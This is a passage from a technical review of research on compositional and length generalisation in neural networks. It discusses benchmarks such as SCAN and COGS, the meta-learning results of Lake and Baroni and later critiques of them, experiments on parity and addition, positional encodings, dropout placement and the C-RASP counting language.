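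Kim and Linzen separated new uses of words from new structures. "The baby liked the hedgehog" uses a word in a new way in a familiar kind of sentence. "The cake on the table burned" is harder because in training a phrase like "on the table" only ever described an object, never a subject. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the easier cases as learning to fill fixed templates. The networks got some of the easier cases right but scored zero or nearly zero on all the new structures, including sentences nested more deeply than in training, such as "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced". People can follow three to five levels of this nesting, but none of the networks got more than 3 per cent right at those depths.

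### What raised the scores

Researchers responded with new architectures. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network that processes word order separately from word meaning and did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, also improved on recurrent ones, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* their errors were unsystematic, so they had probably not fully mastered any of the rules. Success on one benchmark did not necessarily carry over to another. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that even architectures designed for compositional generalisation lost accuracy on CFQ as the divergence grew.

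Ordinary transformers also improved. Kim and Linzen's transformer got 35 per cent of COGS right overall and almost none of the new structures, so it must have got about 41 per cent on the other 18 types of gap. Lake and Baroni's 2023 baseline, a transformer with no special training method, got about 94 per cent on those types. The early results therefore understated what the architecture could learn.

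Part of the difficulty also came from how COGS writes its formulas. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that three incidental details of the formulas greatly affect scores, so a low score does not show that a network has failed to represent the meaning correctly. Kim and Linzen had checked one possible effect of formatting. Their formulas number each person or thing by its position in the sentence, so a deeply nested sentence requires numbers that the network may never have written. But only 0.5 per cent of the errors on deeper nesting had the right structure with the wrong numbers. In about 90 per cent, the network stopped writing too early. Formatting could still affect what a network learns, which is harder to detect from its errors.

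All these scores come from small networks trained from scratch on each benchmark. They do not show how well current language models combine familiar parts. The benchmarks have also been public for years, so a current model's training data may include them.

### Meta-learning for compositionality

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) kept a standard transformer but trained it by meta-learning, which means training a system on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. They called their version meta-learning for compositionality (MLC) and presented it as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

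Each problem is a tiny invented language whose words stand for coloured discs or for ways of arranging them. In one version of the test language, "dax" means a yellow disc, "fep" red, "blicket" pink and "gazzer" green. Three other words arrange the discs:

| Word | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| wif | repeats the disc before it three times | "blicket wif" is pink pink pink |
| zup | puts the second disc between two copies of the first | "fep zup dax" is red yellow red |
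| kiki | swaps the results on either side of it | "dax kiki blicket" is pink yellow |

The network receives 14 study examples that show what the words do, and must then answer a query. The held-out word, "gazzer", appears only once in the study examples, by itself, much as "jump" did in SCAN. To answer "gazzer wif kiki blicket", the network has to apply "wif" to a word it has never seen used with "wif", which gives three green discs, and then put the pink disc before them.

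The network received the query and all the study examples as one long string, separated by special symbols. It was trained on 100,000 such problems, each with its own randomly generated rules. The same word could mean red in one problem and "repeat three times" in the next, so the network could not rely on memorised meanings and had to work them out from the study examples. Its weights stayed fixed at test time, so it could learn a new language only by processing the string, as a large language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

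Lake and Baroni gave the same test to people who had had no comparable training. The 25 participants whose results they kept worked through the study examples in stages and could look at them while answering. They got 80.7 per cent of the queries right, and 72.5 per cent of those whose answers were longer than any in the study examples. In about a quarter of their mistakes, participants gave one disc for each word, as if "wif" were another colour.

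Lake and Baroni report that the best of ten training runs produced a network that got every query right when it gave its most probable answer, and that the average run got 92.9 per cent. When they instead drew answers at random according to the best network's probabilities, it was right 82.4 per cent of the time, close to the human figure, and it made some of the same mistakes as people. This resemblance is less surprising because they had trained the network on a mixture of correct answers and human-like errors, in roughly the proportions that people had produced.

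A symbolic model that knew the correct rules and occasionally made human-like errors predicted people's answers as well as MLC did, so the human results also do not favour a neural network over a symbolic explanation of this task. MLC predicted answers clearly better only in another experiment, in which 29 people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without any study examples. People were also more flexible than the network in some ways. If "dax" means red, people tend to assume that a new word means something else, but they rely on this assumption less when they have seen exceptions. Lake and Baroni found that people followed it in 68.2 per cent of their answers in a follow-up test, while a version of MLC followed it in 98 per cent.

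They also adapted the method to the older benchmarks by swapping the meanings of words between training problems, so that "jump", for example, might sometimes mean WALK. The improvement over an ordinary transformer was large:

| Test | Error rate, ordinary transformer | Error rate, MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new combinations with "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new combinations with "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
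| SCAN, new combinations with "opposite right" | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| COGS, new uses of words | 6.08% | 0.87% |

However, MLC failed every item in SCAN's test of longer outputs and in the three COGS tests of new sentence structures. Swapping word meanings teaches a network to treat words as interchangeable but gives it no practice with longer or more deeply nested structures.

### Retests of the released network

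Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a released network, trained only on correct answers, that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the original study examples, used Lake and Baroni's code to generate 100 query strings, and tried each string with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 strings right under every assignment and 25 wrong under every assignment. Whether it got the other 24 right depended on which word meant which colour, which should make no difference to a system that follows the rules.

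They then looked closely at one failure, which in the vocabulary above corresponds to "fep zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif". The part before "kiki" gives red green red and the part after it gives three greens, so the answer is green green green red green red. The network gave the correct pattern in 46 per cent of 4,320 assignments. Goodale and Mascarenhas put its accuracy at up to 70 per cent because they also accepted a second reading, in which "zup" surrounds everything after it instead of a single disc. But the study examples never use "zup" like that. Lake suggested to them that the fixed order of the study examples might be causing the errors. Shuffling the examples raised accuracy to 64 per cent, or 86 per cent with the second reading included. The network's sensitivity to order is another weakness, because the order has nothing to do with what the words mean.

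Accuracy also depended on the colour of the held-out word. With the examples in their fixed order, the network got 62 per cent right when that colour was green but only 16 per cent when it was yellow.

The original test included an almost identical query, "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", and the network answered it correctly. But this was weak evidence because the answer is six green discs on either reading, so a network that put the parts in the wrong order would still pass if it counted the discs correctly.

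The second reading might explain some of the 25 strings that always failed, because a network that consistently applied an unintended reading would get every answer wrong while still following a rule. The second reading would not explain why the colour yellow causes errors.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed how many times a word like "wif" repeats a disc. In training, every such rule had produced between two and eight discs. The network could not learn to repeat a disc nine times or to leave a single disc unchanged. The failure at nine may be a problem of length, because training had never required a ninth disc, but length cannot explain the failure at one. They then trained new networks without any rules that produced four discs. These networks could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, although their training included three and five. The networks seem to have learned each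 number as a separate case, without learning a general concept of repetition.

However, Lake and Baroni found 26 rules in the original tests that had not occurred in any training problem, and three versions of MLC applied them correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. Each rule arranged two discs in a new pattern of eight. The networks had therefore learned more than a list of rules, but only for patterns of a length they had practised.

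A second critique, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025), examined the 200 problems that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check progress during training. It found that 179 of them used a set of arranging rules that had already occurred together in training, with only the words and colours changed. High scores on these problems could therefore come partly from memory. On the worst problem, the network got only 41 per cent of answers right and regularly treated a word meaning "twice" as if it meant "thrice". The only study example of "twice" also contained "thrice", so the network had to infer the word's meaning, but the examples contained enough information to do so. Some mistakes were expected, because this version of the network had learned to imitate human errors and Woydt and colleagues sampled its answers, but 41 per cent is far below the 82 per cent it achieved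 on the test that people took.

Woydt and colleagues attribute the failures to the network having no chance to check its answer. It has to reply at once, whereas a person might guess a rule, compare it with the examples and revise it. Woydt and colleagues see recent language models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning as progress towards this kind of checking. If they are right, the results are stronger evidence about a small network answering without intermediate reasoning than about neural networks in general.

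Lake and Baroni had acknowledged some of these limits in 2023. They wrote that MLC works when a new problem resembles the training problems as a whole, even if the particular query is new, but that it does not automatically handle kinds of generalisation it has not practised. That caveat covers the failure to repeat a disc nine times, but not the effects of colour and order, which arose on problems of exactly the kind the network had trained on. Even a perfect score would not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation.

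### Bigger networks and more varied data

Making a network bigger did little in the early experiments. Kim and Linzen gave their transformer five times as many weights, and its average accuracy on COGS fell, if anything. More examples helped only if they added the kind of variety the training data lacked. When each new word occurred in 100 training sentences instead of one, all three networks got much better at using words in new roles. The extra sentences could not help with new structures because they contained none.

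On CFQ, too, the number of training examples mattered less than whether they covered the right combinations. The networks stayed above 95 per cent accuracy on random splits even with a tenth of the training data, but fell short of that on the hard splits even with the full training set.

A 2023 comparison with large language models also suggested that the kind of practice can matter more than size. The MLC network had only about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni gave the disc test to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Its best score was 58 per cent, with the examples in order of length, and this fell to 14 per cent when they were in random order. The prompts only asked for the answers, so the results do not show how well GPT-4 could have done by working through the rules step by step, and they are weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

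Training on many related tasks has produced compositional generalisation elsewhere. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a network that, after training on a range of tasks, could combine rules for colours and animals in pairs missing from its study examples. Like people, it did better when similar examples were grouped in blocks than when they were mixed.

But more variety is not always better. The original MLC training data contained many short rules and few long ones. When Goodale and Mascarenhas made every length from two to eight equally common, the network generalised poorly at every length. This is unexpected if diverse data leads to general rules, and it makes it hard to say in advance how much variety, or what kind, a network needs.

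Models can also be combined after training to produce new combinations. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, start with a base model that copies a string and two specialists, one that replaces A with B and one that replaces C with D. At each position, they multiply the base model's probability for each possible next letter by the ratio of each specialist's probability to the base model's. Where the string has an A, the second specialist gives the same probabilities as the base model, so its ratio is 1 and the result equals the first specialist's probability. The combined model makes both replacements, although no single model learned to make both.

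Kumar and colleagues prove that this works whenever each specialist controls its own part of the output. They also combined language models in this way and obtained large gains in coding with little or no loss in mathematical performance. But the condition is strict. Sorting a string and shifting its letters both affect every position, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that combining a specialist in each would produce a model that can do one after the other.

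### What small artificial languages can show

A single unexplained gap in a network's performance on an invented language is enough to show that a particular kind of training does not guarantee a general rule. Invented languages are less suited to showing how often such gaps matter in ordinary use, where most words appear in many different settings.

Some experiments suggest that the problem also occurs in natural languages. Lake and Baroni trained a small network to translate English into French and included the sentence "I am daxy", with its translation, a thousand times. The network then correctly translated only one of eight sentences such as "you are not daxy", but it translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced by "tired", a word it had seen in 80 different constructions. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapts the method behind CFQ to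 questions written by people. Every part of a query, such as "longest" or "river", occurs in training, but combinations such as "longest river" differ as much as possible between training and test. This split can be much harder for a network than one that divides the same data by sentence template.

The comparison with people is the weakest part of the evidence on MLC. The 25 participants answered only ten queries each, on one set of rules. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new strings, but expected that anyone who had practised repeating things three and five times could also repeat them four times. That seems very likely, but it is less clear how people would handle "fep zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", since they already made mistakes on about a fifth of the original queries. Researchers could give people the 100 new strings, varying the colours and the order of the examples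 in the same way. If people also failed on many of them, the network's overall score would look more human, but it would still be surprising if a person did much worse whenever the new word meant yellow.

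## Experiments on inputs longer than those in training

Lake and Baroni's network failed SCAN's test of longer outputs even after meta-learning. Researchers who want to study length by itself mostly train networks on a single task, such as addition or parity, because they can lengthen these problems without adding new symbols or rules.

### Early results on addition and parity

*Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* compared ways of writing numbers for T5, a family of pretrained language models. After training on 1,000 sums in ordinary notation, such as 832, a model got no sums of five or more digits right. One likely reason is that the tokeniser splits numbers irregularly, so that 132 might become 1 and 32 while 232 becomes 23 and 2. With place values written between the digits, as in "8 100 3 10 2", accuracy was close to 100 per cent up to 15 digits.

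In these comparisons, the longest training sums had as many digits as the longest test sums. This was also true when the model failed at 20 digits with numbers written as English words, so it had failed to learn long addition, not to extend a rule. Accuracy with words was only 40 to 60 per cent even between 5 and 15 digits. In separate tests on sums of lengths that training had not covered, larger models did better than smaller ones, but even a model with 3 billion weights did not learn a rule that worked regardless of length.

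Anil and colleagues found much the same with parity. They fine-tuned (trained further) four of Google's LaMDA language models, with between 244 million and 64 billion weights, on strings of 10 to 21 digits, then tested them on strings of 3 to 40. All four were almost perfect at the training lengths and much worse beyond them, and model size made little difference.

Models that Anil and colleagues fine-tuned to write out the running parity still failed on strings longer than those in training. They made mistakes even in the first few steps, which are the same whatever the string's length.

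Worked examples in the prompt helped more. Anil and colleagues retold parity as a story in which people either flip a coin or leave it alone, and put a few short solutions in the prompt of a 128-billion-weight LaMDA without fine-tuning it. The model followed the same format for stories of up to 20 people and did far better than chance. Fine-tuning it with such examples in the prompt raised accuracy further, and the error rate stayed roughly constant from step to step. Even at a constant error rate, longer solutions are more likely to contain a mistake. A model that gets 1 per cent of steps wrong would complete 82 per cent of 20-step solutions without a mistake, but only 67 per cent of 40-step ones.

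The same combination did not help with short computer programs, which the model already handled badly. Anil and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can improve a general procedure that a model already has, but that a model learning a new skill learns a method that works only at the training lengths. To test this, they rewrote the coin problem in an artificial style that the model could not handle before fine-tuning, and the model again failed on longer problems.

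### Untrained positions

In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks fail on longer inputs because they haven't practised with later positions. They trained networks on short inputs with large position numbers. For five symbols, they drew five random numbers between 1 and 2,048 and sorted them, giving, for example, 12, 407, 911, 1,350 and 2,006, where an ordinary encoding would use 1 to 5. The network could still tell which symbol came first, and over many rounds it practised with the whole range of positions.

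They trained 6,000 models on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. Random numbering raised the accuracy of the best model by an average of 12 percentage points over the best earlier method, but the gains varied greatly between tasks. Guessing would score 50 per cent on each of these four:

| Task | Best earlier method | Best with random numbering |
|---|---|---|
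| Finding the symbol missing from a repeated string | 56.5% | 100.0% |
| Reversing a string | 62.3% | 95.1% |
| Adding binary numbers | 54.3% | 64.5% |
| Parity | 51.9% | 52.6% |

Untrained positions therefore explain most of the failure on some tasks but almost none of it on parity, where the order of the digits does not matter. Anil and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by adding blank tokens to both ends of their parity strings and to the written steps, which kept the total length and the distance to the digit the model needed constant. This padding helped, but the models still did badly on longer strings.

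Random numbering also requires the designer to choose a maximum position in advance. If the maximum is far larger than the training lengths, the network may get too little training on each position.

Another option is to leave out the positional encoding. A language model can still recover the order of its tokens, because each token can draw only on itself and earlier ones. If a token averages these evenly, each gets a weight of one-fifth at the fifth position and one-ninth at the ninth, so the weight indicates the position. However, a weight of one-fiftieth would be as new as position 50 to a network trained on inputs of up to 40 tokens.

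Experiments have given conflicting results on whether leaving out positional encoding helps transformers handle longer inputs. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 comparison in which models without positional encoding did better than the alternatives on simple algorithmic tasks. In the 2024 paper's own experiments, models were trained on addition with numbers of up to 40 digits. Those without positional encoding got visibly worse beyond 60 digits, while those with the best encoding stayed close to perfect up to 100.

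### Shortcuts with a limited range

A transformer can compute parity by using attention to count all the 1s at once, then converting the count into "odd" or "even" in a later part of the network. This method is correct and faster than updating a running record digit by digit. But a network that learns the conversion from examples has to learn it separately for each count, so if training never included a string with 35 ones, the network has seen no example showing that 35 is odd.

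Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that transformers have shortcuts for every state-tracking task with a finite number of states. One general method combines neighbouring updates in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on. This takes seven rounds for 100 updates, since seven doublings cover 128, but eight rounds for 200.

Transformers with 1 to 16 layers learned all 19 of Liu and colleagues' tasks on sequences of 100 inputs, with more than 99 per cent accuracy in the best of 20 runs. But on parity, accuracy fell when test strings of the same length contained more or fewer 1s than usual, and fell sharply when the strings were longer. Shifting the position numbers at random during training helped only partly, as did removing them. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, made no errors in any of these tests.

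Anil and colleagues had separated counts from length in a similar way. They kept every string at 30 digits and trained a model on strings with 10 to 20 ones. The model was perfect within that range but no better than guessing outside it. It tended to give one answer when most digits were zeros and the other when most were ones, so it was alternately right and wrong as the number of ones increased.

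Their experiments with computer programs show that a shortcut need not depend on the length of the text. The model was trained on programs of up to 16 lines, each of which set a variable to true or false. It could often handle longer programs if no chain of dependent lines was longer than in training. This suggests that it worked out independent lines in parallel but could not extend the number of successive rounds.

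Liu and colleagues also got transformers to use the slower, step-by-step method by having them write out each state and biasing their attention towards recent tokens. These transformers kept perfect accuracy on longer strings. Anil and colleagues' models wrote out each state but still failed, so writing out the steps is not enough. The model also has to find the right information for the next step.

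### Attention spread over more tokens

Retrieving relevant information gets harder as the input grows, because the attention weights at each step add up to 1. A transformer gives every visible token a score s, raises e (about 2.718) to that score, and divides the result by the sum of these values for all visible tokens. If one relevant token has the score s and the other n − 1 tokens have a score of 0, the relevant token's weight is e^s / (e^s + n − 1). With a score of 5, this is 89 per cent among 20 tokens, 43 per cent among 200 and 7 per cent among 2,000. In a long input, the other tokens can therefore get most of the weight even when the relevant token has the highest score.

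One remedy is to make attention scores grow with input length. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) cites Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax, which multiplies the scores by the logarithm of that length. If the relevant token scores 5 in an input of 20 tokens, it scores 8.8 in one of 200, and its weight rises to 97 per cent instead of falling to 43 per cent.

Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, tested a 3-billion-weight language model with a related form of scaling that also depends on the input's content. They trained the model on texts of about 8,000 tokens, then tested how well it learned tasks from examples in its prompt. With their best training method, scaling raised the model's score by about 4 points at the training length and by 8 points at 64 times that length. This fits the explanation, since attention spreading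 out should do more damage in longer texts.

In the parity experiments with blank tokens, the total number of tokens stayed the same, but a longer string had more real digits that the model could mistake for the one it needed. Anil and colleagues concluded that such distractors were the main reason their fine-tuned models failed.

### Separate solutions for each length

A network might also learn a different solution for each length, so that practice with 10 digits does not help with 11. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how much this happens across more than 200,000 training runs. Their main task was modular addition, in which the network adds a list of numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number, called the modulus. Parity is the case with a modulus of 2. In another task, the network had to work out the combined effect of a list of rearrangements of five objects, which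 depends on the order of the list.

The training examples took three forms. For the list 2 1 0 3 4 and a modulus of 5, the network might see only the answer, 0. It might have to write the running totals, 2 3 3 1 0, after reading the whole list. Or it might have to give each running total as soon as it read the corresponding number. For each form, Ebrahimi and colleagues looked for the smallest training set that let at least one of 15 runs learn the task. They tested on new lists with the same range of lengths as in training. For parity with 2 to 20 digits, they compared a six-layer transformer with two single-layer recurrent networks, an LSTM and a newer design called a Dense-SSM:

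| What training examples show | Transformer | LSTM | Dense-SSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | not learned | 64 examples | 38 examples |
| Running totals after the list | 744 examples | about 13,400 examples | not learned |
| Running total beside each number | about 2,000 examples | 2 examples | 2 examples |

Two examples can be enough because each long string provides up to 20 steps of practice at the same small update. The recurrent networks had trouble when the totals came after the list, probably because they had to hold the whole list in a state of fixed size. Transformers did best with this format, since they can look back at both the list and their own earlier totals. With a modulus of 5, they needed 1,700 examples when the totals came after the list and 2 million when the totals were beside the numbers.

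Even in its best form, the transformer used examples of mixed lengths inefficiently. It learned to add modulo 5 from 30 examples when every list had exactly 10 numbers, but needed about 1,100 when the lists had 2 to 10. Ebrahimi and colleagues measure this with a sharing factor, which is the total number of examples needed to train a separate network for each length, divided by the number needed to train one network on all the lengths together. A factor above 1 means that training on one length helps at others. The transformer's factor was 0.28, so training on several lengths together was harmful, and a single network needed about 3.6 times as many examples as all the separate networks combined.

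With the other two forms of training, the transformer's factor was about 1 or lower. The recurrent networks had factors well above 1, except when they had to write the totals afterwards. The results for rearrangements followed the same pattern.

Ebrahimi and colleagues then tested the networks on lists twice as long as any in training. The transformers scored at about chance in every setting, even those where they had fully learned the training lengths. With running totals beside the numbers, the Dense-SSM was almost perfect in every setting and the LSTM in most. Both recurrent networks failed when they had to write the totals afterwards.

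The sharing factor is stronger evidence for separate solutions than the failure at double length. The transformer followed the design of GPT-2, which by default learns a separate encoding for each position, so untrained positions could have contributed to that failure. Untrained positions cannot explain the low sharing factor, because it covers only lengths that occurred in training. It is less clear how far the finding applies to large language models, because these networks were small, started from random weights and were not trained on natural text.

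### Why digit order matters

Addition raises another problem, because the model has to write the digits of the answer in some order. People write 4758 + 3247 = 8005 from left to right, but calculate it from right to left. To write the 8 first, a model must already have computed whether the column 4 + 3 receives a carry. The next two columns, 7 + 2 and 5 + 4, each add up to 9, so each passes on a carry only if it receives one. The first digit of the answer therefore depends on the last column, 8 + 7. If the second number were 3241, the last column would produce no carry and the answer would be 7999.

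Writing all the numbers backwards turns the sum into 8574 + 7423 = 5008. Each step now needs only two digits and the carry from the step before:

| Step | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 and 7 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 and 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 and 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 and 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The model does not need to write down the carry, because it can work it out from the previous step. In step 2 the digit written, 0, is smaller than 5 + 4, so the column must have produced a carry. A longer sum has more steps, but no step gets harder. In the usual order, the first digit can depend on a chain of carries as long as the number. Such long chains are rare in random sums, because two random digits add up to 9 only a tenth of the time. This may be why networks can do moderately well in the usual order.

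Zhou and colleagues found that reversing the digits improved length generalisation with every positional encoding they compared. With digits in the usual order, accuracy fell beyond 60 digits even with the best encoding, and they attribute this decline to carries. During training, accuracy rose gradually with the usual order but abruptly with reversed digits.

### Matching digits by their place

Reversing the digits makes each step simple, but the model still has to find the right two digits to add. When Zhou and colleagues trained models on 10-digit sums and tested them on 11 digits, a common error was to use a digit next to the correct one instead. They addressed this with index hints, letters that mark matching places. The reversed sum becomes a8b5c7d4 + a7b4c2d3 = a5b0c0d8, and to write the digit after "c" the model finds the other two digits that follow a "c". The hints for each sum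 were consecutive symbols from a random part of an ordered list of 102, so that the model was trained on all of them. Without hints, no encoding allowed the models to generalise beyond 40 digits.

Zhou and colleagues' best method for teaching addition combined reversed digits, index hints and random position numbers with a position encoding called FIRE. FIRE treats the distance between two tokens roughly as a fraction of the text so far, on a logarithmic scale, so the values stay between 0 and 1 however long the input is. They trained a transformer with 25 million weights on 30 million additions of numbers with up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs got more than 98 per cent of additions right at 100 digits, 2.5 times the maximum training length. The earlier methods they list reached between 1 and 1.5 times the training length.

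The other nine runs varied widely on longer inputs, although they differed only in their starting weights. All ten were perfect at the training lengths. Changing the order of the data or stopping training at a different point also affected the results. Anil and colleagues had seen similar variation on parity when they changed settings such as the learning rate, although none of their networks did well on longer strings.

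Designers can also build the matching into the positional encoding. Abacus embeddings label each digit with its place within its own number, which allowed networks trained on 20-digit sums to add 100-digit numbers. Position coupling, a closely related method, gives the same position number to tokens that belong together. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with string reversal. The input symbols get the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the output symbols get the same numbers in descending order, so each output symbol shares its number with the input symbol it copies.

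Golowich and colleagues argue that length generalisation is easier when each new token depends on only a few earlier ones. They varied this number in artificial tasks and found that generalisation improved steadily as the number fell. Reversed addition meets this condition, since each digit depends on only a few others at any length. Parity meets it if the model writes out the running parity, but not if the model must answer at once, because the answer then depends on every digit. C-RASP, a small counting language, offers another way to predict which tasks models will generalise on.

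Hints and coupled positions require someone to know in advance which tokens belong together, but in some tasks the matching depends on the input. For those tasks, Golowich and colleagues train the transformer to predict the position numbers as well as the tokens, and they report considerable length generalisation on tasks that ordinary position coupling cannot handle.

### Repeating one computation

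Other remedies change the architecture so that longer inputs get more computation. A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, as *ALTA*'s addition program does.

Gong, Liu and Teng (2025) propose in *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* that looping also makes it easier for training to find complex patterns. In a small experiment on predicting the next symbol, a network with one attention layer mastered simple sequences and then stopped improving, while a network that applied its layer three times continued to improve on complex sequences, from 45 to 55 per cent. But the looped network also did three times as many rounds of attention, so the comparison does not separate the effect of repetition from that of extra computation.

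A looped network also needs a way to determine when to stop. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) proposes a learned stopping rule that is partly random. The networks are trained on binary addition and other tasks with lengths below 20, then tested on lengths of up to 60. They get credit only if the whole output is correct.

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) describes a network that is much more restricted than a transformer in what it can learn. Every position follows the same learned rule and updates its state using only its neighbours, and the updates continue until nothing changes. At test time, the network also rounds its states to discrete values so that small numerical errors cannot build up. After training on 16-digit addition, it added million-digit numbers with 100 per cent accuracy.

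This result shows that a neural network can learn addition from short examples and extend it almost without limit. A rule that combines two digits and a carry has only 200 possible inputs, so one could check them all, which would give a better reason for confidence than a test score. The drawback is that the design suits tasks in which information can pass between neighbouring positions. To use a fact from the beginning of a long document, such a network would have to pass it through every position in between, whereas attention can reach it in one step.

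A person who understands addition can still make a mistake in a 100-digit sum, so Wei is too strict in arguing that, for a rule without exceptions, any accuracy below 100 per cent proves that a network has not learned the rule at all. Zhou and colleagues set aside two runs with almost no correct answers and found that more than 90 per cent of the wrong answers in the other runs had just one wrong digit. Mistakes were about equally common with and without carries, and overall were spread fairly evenly across the number. A mostly correct procedure that occasionally fails would produce errors like these, although they still make the network unreliable on long sums.

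### Longer training and dropout

A network can also get worse at handling long inputs as training continues. In October 2026, Vasylenko and colleagues trained language models with 400 million weights on texts of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on texts two to four times as long. With weight decay, a standard technique that pulls weights towards zero, performance on the long texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then declined. Without weight decay, the peak came at 44,000 steps and was 55 per cent higher, but by the end of training performance had fallen to almost half its peak. The researchers describe this as overfitting to the training length.

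Their remedy is dropout, which sets some of the numbers inside a network to zero at random during training and enlarges the rest to compensate. Dropout is an old technique, but they argue that developers usually put it in the wrong place, just before a step that rescales each list of numbers to a standard size. That step measures size by squaring the numbers, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Suppose dropout turns the list 1, 1, 1, 1 into 2, 0, 2, 0. The average is still 1, but the size rises from 1 to 1.41. The rescaling step then divides each number by 1.41, so the average falls to 0.71. Dropout is turned off after training, so the average stays at 1 and later layers receive larger values on average than they did in training. Applying dropout after the rescaling avoids this mismatch.

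Vasylenko and colleagues tested the change on SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, by training it further on texts of about 4,000 tokens. They restricted some of its attention layers to the 4,000 most recent tokens in every case. The model then had to find a single piece of information in a longer text:

| Further training | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
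| No dropout | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dropout before rescaling | 100% | 82.2% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Dropout after rescaling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On a broader set of long-text tasks, the gains were smaller. Dropout after rescaling lowered the score at the training length from 83.5 to 74.1. At eight times that length, the model with dropout scored 25.5, compared with close to zero without it. A refined version of the method lost less at the training length.

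Zhou and colleagues found that dropout severely harmed length generalisation on addition problems. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute this to where the dropout was placed. Their results make that plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from tasks that involve finding, copying and using information in long texts. These tasks do not require a model to update a running total thousands of times.

Developers of large language models mostly avoid relying on length generalisation by training further on longer texts. A model can also generate longer problems for its own training. Training on longer inputs raises the length limit but doesn't remove it. SmolLM3's developers trained it on another 100 billion tokens, including longer texts. The resulting model scored 78.2 on learning from examples in the prompt at 64,000 tokens, but only 4.6 at 128,000. The version with the refined dropout and attention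 scaling was trained further on only 1.5 billion tokens, in texts of about 8,000 tokens, and scored 72.8 at 64,000 tokens and 74.1 at 128,000.

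## Theorems on when transformers generalise to longer inputs

Transformers with the right weights can compute parity, but those Liu and colleagues trained failed on longer strings. A theory of length generalisation therefore has to identify the tasks where training on short inputs is likely to produce weights that also work on long ones.

In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2024), Hattie Zhou, Bradley and colleagues proposed the RASP-L conjecture, which holds that transformers are likely to generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that a simple RASP-L program can solve. RASP is a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer, and RASP-L is a version that limits how programs can use token positions. A simple RASP-L program that solves a task works the same way at every length, so a network that learns it from short inputs has also learned to handle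 long ones.

Experiments supported the conjecture, but nobody had proved a link between a task having a RASP-L program and transformers generalising to longer inputs on that task. RASP-L was also defined too loosely for anyone to prove that a task has no such program. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out both gaps in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* and address them with C-RASP, a small counting language with exact rules.

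### Programs that count

A C-RASP program computes values at each position of its input, using only that position and earlier ones. It can test which symbol is at a position, count the positions so far that satisfy a condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine conditions with "and" and "not". The program's answer is the value of its last condition at the end of the input.

MAJORITY, the task of deciding whether a string has more a's than b's, takes three lines:

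1. A(i) = the number of a's up to position i
2. B(i) = the number of b's up to position i
3. M(i) is true if A(i) − B(i) > 0

On the string abbaa, the program computes these values and accepts the string, because M is true at the last position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | b | a | a |
| A − B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| M | true | false | false | false | true |

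A transformer can do the same by spreading its attention evenly over the symbols so far, which gives it the fractions of a's and b's. Comparing these fractions gives the same result as comparing the counts. With enough numerical precision, the same weights would work for an input of five symbols or five million.

Programs can also count the positions where a condition on other counts holds. For example, a string of brackets is balanced if, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and the two totals are equal at the end. A program can check the first condition by counting the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far and requiring that count to be zero. This program has depth two because it counts positions by comparing other counts, while the MAJORITY program has depth one.

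### Why PARITY has no program

A C-RASP program can count the 1s in a string, but it can only compare the result with other counts or fixed numbers. It could test whether the count is 1, 3 or 5, but a finite program can contain only finitely many such tests. A network that has learned "odd" or "even" separately for each count in its training data has the same problem.

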